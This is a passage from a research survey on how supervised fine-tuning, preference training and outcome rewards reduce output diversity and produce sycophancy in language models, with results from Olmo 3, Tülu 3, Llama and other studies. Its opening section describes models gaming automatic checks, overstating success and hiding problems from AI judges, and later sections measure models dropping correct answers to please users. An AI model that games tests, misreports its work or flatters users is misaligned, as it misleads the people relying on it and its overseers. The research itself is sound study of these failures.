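A conjecture that circulated online in 2026 extends this reasoning to how models fail. According to the conjecture, each type of loss function produces a recognizable kind of misbehaviour, and the more a developer uses one type, the more of that misbehaviour appears. The conjecture treats approval from another language model as a separate category from human approval. This split doesn't follow from the mathematics, since the tilt is the same whoever supplies the reward, but the tricks that fool people may differ from those that fool language models.

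| Training signal | Conjectured misbehaviour | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | The whole range of human vices, including spite, pride and jealousy | Frequent vices in a base model that are rare in its training text |
| Human approval | Flattery and agreement | No rise in sycophancy between the SFT model and the preference-trained one |
| Automatic checks | Meeting the letter of the check by any available means | Cheating that keeps only its inherited share of passing answers |
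| Approval from a language model | Overstating success and hiding problems where the judge is easily fooled | Equal honesty on work that the judge can check and work that it cannot |

In the third row, the conjecture and the filter result lead to different predictions. If training only filters, it can make cheats inherited from the base model more frequent but cannot add new ones. The conjecture predicts that training will find whatever satisfies the check, including strategies that the base model almost never tried. Comparing an RL-Zero model with its own base on the same tasks would help show which prediction is right.

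A model trained on several signals may become reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It would then cheat the tests when it expects an automatic check and oversell its work when it expects a judge. Alternatively, training may remove every trick that either grader catches and leave those that get past both. Tasks with both a test suite and a judge can help distinguish these possibilities. A reward-seeking model should produce a mixture of crude test-cheating and empty boasting. If training has instead left only the tricks that neither grader catches, the work should pass the tests and read well but still fail to do what the user wanted.

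## Diversity measured at each stage of training

If real training followed the mathematics, supervised fine-tuning would reproduce the variety in its examples, preference training would narrow the choice among equally good answers, and outcome-only training would not affect that choice. The most direct way to check this is to save a copy of one base model after each stage of training and run the same prompts many times on every copy.

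Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using 7-billion-parameter models trained to summarize text. RLHF helped the models handle unfamiliar inputs, but their summaries varied less than those of models trained with SFT alone. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* then examined each step of the pipeline separately and found that SFT and the reward step had different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished answers. Both studies covered only the RLHF pipeline, so neither included a model trained on outcomes alone.

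### Three lines from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) filled that gap using Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base.

The Think line reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by outcome-only reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. It then went through its own DPO and the same reinforcement learning stage as Think. The RL-Zero line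 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six models were trained on mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks, two of them for longer than the rest. The three lines and the base model give 13 checkpoints in total.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each checkpoint 15 tasks, most of them with 500 prompts, and sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The tasks included news summaries, programming, school mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers.

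They used four measures of diversity. The lexical measure counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length, and the semantic measure is the average distance between the answers' vectors. The logical measure uses a classifier to check whether the answers imply or contradict one another. The fourth, the Vendi score, gives an effective number of different answers. Like the effective number of story endings used earlier, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it also accounts for how similar the answers are, so two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 types. The Vendi score and the semantic measure use the same vectors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

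### Where the variety disappears

The table gives the percentage of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of diversity happened during SFT. In the Instruct row, SFT started from a model that had already fallen to 38% and raised its diversity to 62%. Broader training examples may have restored some variety, although Karouzos and colleagues point out that retraining a collapsed model may have its own dynamics. DPO then removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining diversity. It had little to remove in Think, where the preferred and rejected answers were probably both close to what the model usually wrote.

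So preference training does narrow a model that still has variety to lose, as the tilt formula predicts. The larger loss during SFT may come partly from the texts Olmo 3 imitated, which were written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 models. DeepSeek-R1 had been through both outcome and preference training, and the GPT-4 models had been through preference training. An SFT stage that copies their texts can pass on whatever sameness those methods produced. The 62% loss therefore measures the effect of imitating these chatbots, and imitating several thousand human writers might reduce diversity much less. The amount of data also matters. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that small, curated datasets often lead a model to overfit the dominant patterns and neglect the rarer ones.

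Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to collect examples from more than one or two teacher models. Their results suggest this would help only to a limited extent, because Instruct had broader data than Think but still finished slightly less diverse.

The last stage used the same kind of reward in both supervised lines, but on average it added four points in Think and removed five in Instruct. Instruct lost much more on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. DPO had raised Instruct's semantic distance on these problems from 0.105 to 0.141, and outcome rewards then cut it to 0.078. That drop equals 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any single stage other than SFT. RL-Zero's mathematics model kept 90% of the base model's diversity on the same problems. Outcome rewards can evidently make answers much less diverse on the tasks they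 check, and the size of the effect depends on the starting model.

RL-Zero's 93% diversity figure is the best evidence in the study that outcome rewards need not make a model's output much less varied. This evidence has a serious limitation, because the training barely changed accuracy. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, the six RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. By comparison, R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems had risen about fivefold. Training that has little effect on accuracy may also have little effect on diversity. The two Olmo models trained for longer kept about as much variety as the others, which is mildly reassuring, but they also solved no more of the problems.

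The 93% is also an average over uneven results. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost almost half of the base model's semantic distance, although their Vendi scores barely moved. Karouzos and colleagues rank instruction-following rewards highest for preserving variety (99%) and code rewards lowest (88%). But the top score depends heavily on one code-reasoning task, where the instruction-following model's semantic distance was twice the base model's. The ranking is only a hypothesis because each type of reward had just one or two training runs.

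### Better stories of fewer kinds

Quality and variety conflicted most in creative writing. Across 16 stories written to the same prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different types, while the finished Think and Instruct models both produced 2.6. Yet when GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, compared their stories with the base model's, it chose theirs more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models, which had received no reward for writing, kept between 6.7 and 7.0 types and won about half of their comparisons.

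The post-trained models varied their wording. Think's lexical diversity on these prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The logical measure hardly changed, so the stories still contradicted one another about what happened. In the example of the bear who goes to the beach, the bears would have different names and troubles, described in different words, but the stories would have similar overall content. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that post-training had made the model more inventive. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of this research, lists studies that used "diversity" for lexical, syntactic and semantic variation, and describes one in which instruction tuning raised lexical diversity but lowered syntactic and semantic diversity.

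Some of the base model's variety may be unwanted. Its low lexical score suggests that many of its stories were repetitive, which is more likely at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues lowered it so that all models ran under the same conditions. Texts that stray from the prompt also count as different types of story. The 97% win rate comes from a language model's judgments, which may favor the kind of writing that post-trained models produce. Karouzos and colleagues treat these win rates as supplementary. The result shows that post-training improved the average story, at least as judged by one model, and reduced the number of different types of story. It does not show whether the best of many base-model stories would be more creative than the best of many from Think.

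### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Diversity can fall because a model has improved. Suppose a base model answers an arithmetic problem 16 times. Eight answers are right, reached by two different methods, and the other eight are all wrong in different ways. If training corrected the wrong answers and kept both methods in use, overall diversity would fall, but the model would have lost nothing of value.

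Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring semantic diversity twice on the six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the first figure drops by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and the rest comes from removing errors. Narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on tests of following precise instructions, such as a required format, and 57–64% in mathematics. On two sets of programming tasks, it accounted for 38% (MBPP) and under 10% (HumanEval).

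These shares depend on how diversity is measured. The vectors came from a model made for sentences, so they compare programs only crudely. When the team compared code structure instead, Think's correct HumanEval solutions were noticeably alike, while those from the base and RL-Zero models remained varied. This matches the prediction that a pass/fail reward only filters out incorrect solutions.

Variety among correct answers is useful when a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. With 16 samples, this majority vote raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%. The RL-Zero models gained 22–26 points, and Think, which had little room to improve, gained 0.4. A fairer comparison is between models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero's mathematics model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model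 had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think version gained 7. Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. If a model gives the misconception most often, the vote selects it even when some samples are correct.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) made quality part of their measure of diversity. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specified a function's input but not what the function should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test, even if their code differed. The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and included Tülu models at several stages of training.

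Preference-trained models had more of this effective diversity than SFT or base models because they produced more valid programs, even though their code was less varied in wording and structure. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the SFT models, by 1.3 standard deviations. To illustrate with invented numbers, an SFT model might write 10 valid programs out of 32, all different, while a preference-trained model might write 28, of which 16 are different. The preference-trained model repeats itself more but still gives the user six more distinct programs to choose from.

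The pairwise score behind these comparisons counts a working program and a broken one as fully different. Sixteen identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, while four identical working programs and 28 broken ones would score 0.23. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more working copies of the same program, until they make up half the total. The advantage of preference training in code is probably real, but this score may exaggerate it.

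For stories, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, then multiplied the difference between two stories by both quality ratings. Two stories with quality 0.3 and difference 0.8 score 0.07, and two with quality 0.8 and difference 0.3 score 0.19. The preference-trained models scored higher on this measure too, although their stories were less varied by the similarity ratings alone. The Olmo 3 study found the same trade-off between quality and variety but weighted quality differently.

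The strongest results in this study came from the group labelled "RL". They are limited evidence about the three regimes because the group combines Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human feedback, with Tülu 3 models, which were trained with DPO and then, in the final stage, with automatic checks.

### Random numbers, games and poems

In some tasks, such as picking a random number between 0 and 10, no answer is better than another, so a model that favours one has become less diverse without improving. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for such a number until each had given 1,500 usable replies. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. Every post-trained version favoured 7 and departed from an even spread by roughly ten times as much as the base models, or more. Changing the temperature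 did not solve the problem.

When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained models spread their choices more evenly than the base models, but mainly by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten numbers from this range usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. All the post-trained models most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base models most often produced sequences with three, as expected by chance.

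West and Potts then tested the models in games where being predictable is a disadvantage. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of several hiding places while an opponent looked in the place the model gave the highest probability. A perfectly random player would win 86% of the rounds. Because the Tülu 3 versions come from successive stages of training, the results also show when in training the model became more predictable.

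| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rounds won, 8 billion parameters | Rounds won, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3 after outcome rewards | 22.4% | 33.2% |

SFT reduced diversity the most here as well, and DPO reduced it almost as much. Training on outcome rewards came last and lowered it by another two or three points, in models that had already become predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the larger base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and Meta's own post-trained version lost 50 more than it won. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss.

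For the poetry test, West and Potts collected four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions, with five poems per model in each contest. Human judges made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, based on originality, pleasantness or simple preference. They found the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, the most preferred on one and the most pleasant on none. Its coffee poem opened with adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the morning.

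Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model fitted to such judgements would learn to reward pleasantness but not originality. The study is small, with four contests and one winner in each, but it tests for novelty directly, unlike the embedding measures. The word "creative" needs care here because the base model's poems were new, yet readers mostly liked them least.

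### Sameness that is already in the base model

In the number experiment, the base models' most common number was also 7, so post-training enlarged an existing preference. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) generalize from this kind of case. They argue that a model learns to give similar answers in pretraining, and that later stages only reveal or strengthen this tendency.

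Researchers drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at different stages of training. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and outcome rewards raised it only slightly, and the requests with the most similar answers after SFT still had the most similar answers afterwards. This is consistent with the Olmo 3 measurements, in which DPO removed a large share of Instruct's variety on average but had its greatest effect on summaries and code reasoning. On stories and questions of value, SFT had already caused most of the loss.

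To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors used the format "[topic] is a [something]" but didn't mention the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still developed favourite metaphors for four of the five. The fine-tuning data taught it only the format, so the favourites presumably came from pretraining.

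Next, the team added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data and repeated the training from the start. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison's share rose to 48–92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison reached only 1–12%. In a further version, the added metaphors compared the topics to food, including one that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Given exactly the same request, the trained model did not reproduce the food comparisons. It most often compared time to a river (48% of answers).

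Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their follow-up experiment weakens the claim that it cannot introduce it. When they repeated the odd metaphor for time in the training data, five to seven copies, less than 1% of a small dataset, were enough for the model to adopt it. Commercial SFT sets contain millions of examples, often from a few teacher models, and could easily repeat a teacher's habits often enough to instil them. The experiment does show that SFT needs far less repetition to amplify an idea the model already favours than to introduce a new one.

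The last experiment used no training. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the team put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of the completions called time a river. With the same added words, the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models called time a thief in 85% and 76% of completions. Time was the most extreme of the five topics. For the other four, the most common comparison made up 16% to 56% of completions.

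A cheerful assistant's greeting can thus make a base model sound like a chatbot, including in its choice of metaphor. One possible explanation is that the preference for river and thief metaphors comes from human writing, and that any prompt for a conventional answer will bring it out. The few-shot version of the test supports this, since a prompt containing three familiar metaphors about life, love and anger, without an assistant, also produced strong favourites. Another is that these base models were trained on chatbot conversations from the web, and the greeting led them to imitate those. Testing a base model from before ChatGPT would help to distinguish these explanations, but Fortier and colleagues used only recent ones. They also made only a preliminary check of the pretraining data, in which a metaphor's frequency did not by itself predict convergence.

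Their findings are compatible with the Olmo 3 losses. A base model spreads probability over the different kinds of document that a prompt could begin. Suppose there are four kinds, all equally likely, and each has two equally likely endings that no other kind shares. The effective number of endings is eight. Training that restricts the model to one kind, a helpful reply, leaves two. Measured diversity falls by three-quarters, although the probabilities within each kind of document have not changed. This would explain why a greeting has an effect like that of SFT. It can't be the whole explanation, because the favourites sometimes changed between the Llama base model and its post-trained versions, and because DPO further reduced diversity in models that already responded as assistants.

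### Whether the variety is deleted or hidden

If post-training only changes which answers are most likely, users can still get the missing variety with the right prompt, but no prompt will recover it if training has destroyed the model's ability to produce the other answers.

Karouzos and colleagues looked for hidden variety in the Think models by giving them an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, and diversity stayed low on most tasks. They conclude that the collapse in diversity lies in the weights and cannot be addressed when the model is in use, but their figures contain exceptions. On summaries of news articles, the finished Think model's semantic distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.28. Its win rate on these summaries also dropped by 48 points, so much of the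 recovered variety was probably bad summaries. Removing the reasoning is also only one way of prompting differently. Another, Verbalized Sampling, brought back much of the missing variety in a Tülu 3 model's poems, so at least that part was still in the model.

Alignment may also have moved some of the variety from between answers to within each answer. Asked a contested question ten times, a base model might argue for a different view each time, while a chatbot gives ten similar answers that each list several views. A study in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* found that alignment made answers more alike but included more perspectives in each, partly because the answers were longer. This helps a reader who wants an overview, but not one who wants ten different stories.

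Another way to recover variety is to use the base model alongside the post-trained one when generating answers. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first compared the two kinds of model on ordinary user requests. Among ten answers, the Llama 3 base model gave 8.1 different ones on average and its post-trained counterpart gave 2.6, but a reward model scored the post-trained model's answers six times as high. Their method, BACo, has the two models write one answer together, using a simple rule to select which model writes each word. In the best version, the post-trained model writes if its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes whenever it is unsure, meaning that its most likely option has a probability below a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the base model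 write more of the text.

On one benchmark of open-ended requests, four human raters gave the joint answers an average quality of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the post-trained model alone. They also found the joint set more creative for 80% of the prompts. On real user conversations the margin was smaller, 62% to 38%. The base model contributed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on. This may be because the first few words largely settle which idea an answer pursues, and the post-trained model can then carry out an idea it would rarely have chosen.

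The variety in BACo's output comes from the base model, so BACo does not show that variety survives inside the post-trained model. When Wang and colleagues paired two post-trained models using the same rule for choosing words, the benefit almost disappeared. On a measure of how much of the range between high variety and high quality a method can cover, the base and post-trained pair scored 0.47, and the two post-trained models scored 0.01.

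Questions of value provide the clearest test of whether training hides diversity or removes it. Think had lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts on which people from different backgrounds disagree, but that figure covers only answers to prompts that specify no point of view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) also measured what models could say on request. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as putting the individual first or putting the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT to favour one side, and ran further tests with DPO and RLHF. At many points during training, they asked each model for its own answer and then told it to answer from each side in turn.

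Under SFT, the models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly every new question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At that stage they could still argue for the other side if asked. With more training, this ability declined too, including on topics that the training had left out. In the DPO and RLHF runs, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse. By the end of training, the Llama model picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side it had been told to take. The ability to argue for the other side lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some could still write a case for a view after they had stopped selecting it in multiple-choice questions.

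Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which answer it called for. They showed a model both answers and a description of one side, and asked which answer matched the description. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also chose the wrong answer here. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

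By the definition above, the opposing view was lost, since instructions no longer produced it. But the team then trained the collapsed Llama models briefly on the matching task alone, with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, the models could again follow either side on more than 90% of new questions, up from almost none, and they mostly kept their trained default. Because the skills returned so quickly, and on questions outside the training set, they were probably still present in the weights in some form. Part of the recovery may have carried over directly from the matching questions, which were worded similarly to the instructions. The training that caused the collapse was also deliberately one-sided, with a single right answer to each dilemma, which is harsher than the mixture of aims used to train a commercial chatbot. A default can therefore collapse long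 before the alternatives become unreachable, and even an alternative that no prompt produces may need only a little retraining to recover.

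## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Researchers have also tested saved copies of a model after each training stage to find out where sycophancy comes from. The earliest measurements did not fit well with the common explanation, which is that sycophancy comes from preference training. That explanation relies on people's tendency to prefer answers that match their own views, which Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

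Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models a short biography that revealed a user's views, then asked a question on which people disagree. Large pretrained models already tended to pick the answer that matched the user's views, and RLHF did not remove this tendency or strengthen it much. The team suspected that the tendency came from conversations between like-minded people in web text. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same tendency in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more. It was stronger after instruction tuning, in this case SFT.

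The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then gave OpenAI's base models one of Perez's tests, on opinions about language research. The base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size. Some of OpenAI's later assistants agreed strongly with the user, including text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by a form of imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Chatbot text on the web can't explain why the base-model results differ from Perez's and Wei's, because the models that Perez and Wei tested were older than ChatGPT.

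### How far a claim moves a model

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies measured two different behaviours and used a score that does not separate influence from confidence. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 have separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at release, while Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral have only a base model and a released assistant. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base.

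The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA and a set from Sharma and colleagues. Each model saw every question once on its own and then with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The team varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke, for a total of 81 prompts per question. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and the team measured the probability the model gave each option letter at that point.

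In each comparison, firmness is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces firmness. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60% and the wrong answer, B, 15%. C then leads by $\log(0.60/0.15)=1.39$ in log-odds. If the user suggests B and this shifts the log-odds toward B by 2, B ends up ahead by 0.61 and the answer flips. After post-training, suppose the same model gives C 96% and B 1%, a lead of 4.56. Even if the suggestion now shifts the log-odds by 3, C stays ahead by 1.56, or nearly five to one. The suggestion has more influence on the post-trained model, but a test that counts flips would show less sycophancy.

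The real models changed in much this way. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the question set, while accuracy on MMLU rose by at most three percentage points. Half of a released model's answers had a probability of at least 0.89, although the models got only 57–71% of the MMLU questions right. A large lead makes right and wrong answers equally hard to change, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show good judgement. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model answered correctly into five groups by firmness and compared models at similar leads.

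*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found the same pattern in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. On identical questions, base models flipped 23.3% of the time and their post-trained versions 16.3%. The median lead was 10.75 higher after post-training, but pressure also moved the post-trained models further, by a median of 2.67. After both figures were rescaled to each model's own spread of leads, the increase in the lead was still large, but the difference in how far pressure moved the models was indistinguishable from zero.

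The improvement also depended on model size. In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the post-trained model was more robust to the kind of pressure that affected it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested shifted towards a claim placed before the question. The shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and larger with "I insist" than with "I think the answer might be". The team chose ten such comparisons and checked, on each question set, whether each base model and its released descendant agreed on which version had the larger effect. They agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

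Credibility only partly explains this ranking, because an insistent user usually moved the models more than a professor did. Part of the effect also comes from merely mentioning an option, rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this sentence, and the professor or the user added roughly one point of log-odds, so these models do defer, but only modestly.

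Imitation should also produce this effect, since a document where a professor says the answer is B is more likely to continue with B. Post-training increased the effect in some lineages. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, answers attributed to the professor or the user ended up two to four points above answers that were merely mentioned, while the Llama 3.1 assistant and Tülu-3 stayed close to their common base model.

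In a check on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the user's opinion swayed large base models about as much as small ones. In both base models and assistants, the professor's influence grew relative to the user's as model size increased.

### Giving up a stated answer

For the second behaviour, the team replied to the model's answer with, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gave no reason and suggested no other answer. The team excluded OLMo-2's base model from this test because it stopped answering with a letter.

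The other three base models mostly kept their correct answers. They abandoned almost none of their firmest ones and at most 20% at every other level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5 on its least firm answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers, and Llama 3.1's assistant abandoned nearly all of them. They also abandoned 6–52% of their firmest answers. At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its own base model.

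Sycophancy had already risen after SFT. Among the Tülu-3 models, the SFT checkpoint gave in to the user most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. Preference training is therefore not necessary for sycophancy, and its effect depends on the training recipe.

When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12–52% of their answers when it came before the question. OLMo-2's post-trained versions switched on all the answers they were most certain of. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would switch less often when it was more certain. Qwen2.5's assistant did switch less often when it was more certain, and on the answers it was most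 certain of, it switched less often than its base model.

It is less certain that base models keep their answers when challenged than that assistants change theirs. A base model continuing a transcript may just copy the last answer letter it sees. Copying would keep its answer stable when the user objects without naming another letter. It would also explain why Llama 3.1's base model switched to a named alternative about half the time, no matter how firm its first answer was. Because of that result, "largely absent from base models" applies only when the user objects without naming an alternative.

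### Why similar tests gave opposite results

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about claims in the prompt in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, although four of their five model families were the same as Yao's. They tested seven misleading cues, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers and a fabricated earlier reply by the model. They report that base models almost never followed these cues and that susceptibility comes largely from post-training. In OLMo-2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

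The study gives the number of question pairs on which each model flipped to the cued answer and the number on which it kept the correct one. Readers can use these counts to calculate how many usable answers each model gave and what share of them flipped.

| Model family | Base: usable pairs | Base: flipped | Assistant: usable pairs | Assistant: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 12,686 | 47% |
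| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 54% | 15,583 | 24% |

Four of the base models produced at most a third as many usable pairs as their assistants. Yet Yao and colleagues found that base models and assistants from three of these four families had similar accuracy on MMLU. The base models probably produced so few usable pairs because Gupta and colleagues gave them the same text as the assistants, with the user's message ending in an instruction to reply with a single letter. Yao and De Marez both ended their prompts with a slot for the answer, and found that base models flipped more often than most assistants.

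A base model that printed the same letter every time would get about a quarter of four-option questions right and would never flip. This may have happened on one small set of questions, where the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 base models all had exactly 81 resisted cues and no flips. Qwen2.5's base model, which gave far more usable answers, flipped more often than its assistant version. Its pretraining data included text that earlier Qwen assistants had written or filtered, so it may have learned to answer and defer like an assistant. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it.

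Their measurements inside the models agree better with Yao's. They tried to predict from a base model's internal activity which questions its assistant would give in on. The presence of a user's suggestion improved the prediction by 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the other cues improved it by 0.03 on average. An explicit suggestion evidently affects a base model's internal activity, even where this test recorded almost no flips.

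Another disagreement probably comes from a misreading. Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small base models abandon about half of their answers under a bare challenge. The paper reports rates of 40.7% for a Gemma 3 model and 51.7% for a Llama 3.2 model. But in its results, "base" means the model before the researchers altered its internal activity, and the sample replies are those of an assistant, with phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" The models were most likely post-trained, and their rates are consistent with Yao's results for post-trained models.

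### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

For Olmo 3, the sharpest rise in sycophancy came during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study could answer and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. The 7-billion-parameter model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after preference training with DPO. The study did not include the base model.

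Nothing in the preference data obviously explains this increase in sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to the user in any of them. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues, which treats each prompt separately, would predict that training on such data reduces agreement with false premises. Training instead made the model more sycophantic on a different kind of prompt.

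Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected text, and the larger model happened to give way under pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the team kept the same answers but swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 12% for the SFT model.

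When the training was repeated with 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Plain imitation of the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The signal was also spread across many examples. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious ones did not reduce sycophancy, and a random 75,000 were enough to produce the full effect.

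The same explanation may account for Tülu-3, where DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in both this study and Yao's. Tülu-3's developers drew the answers from a large pool of models and had a GPT model judge them. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu-3 on Qwen3 pairs, sycophancy more than doubled. No human chose between the answers in any of these experiments, so they show what preference training can pass on from other models but provide little evidence about how much people like flattery.

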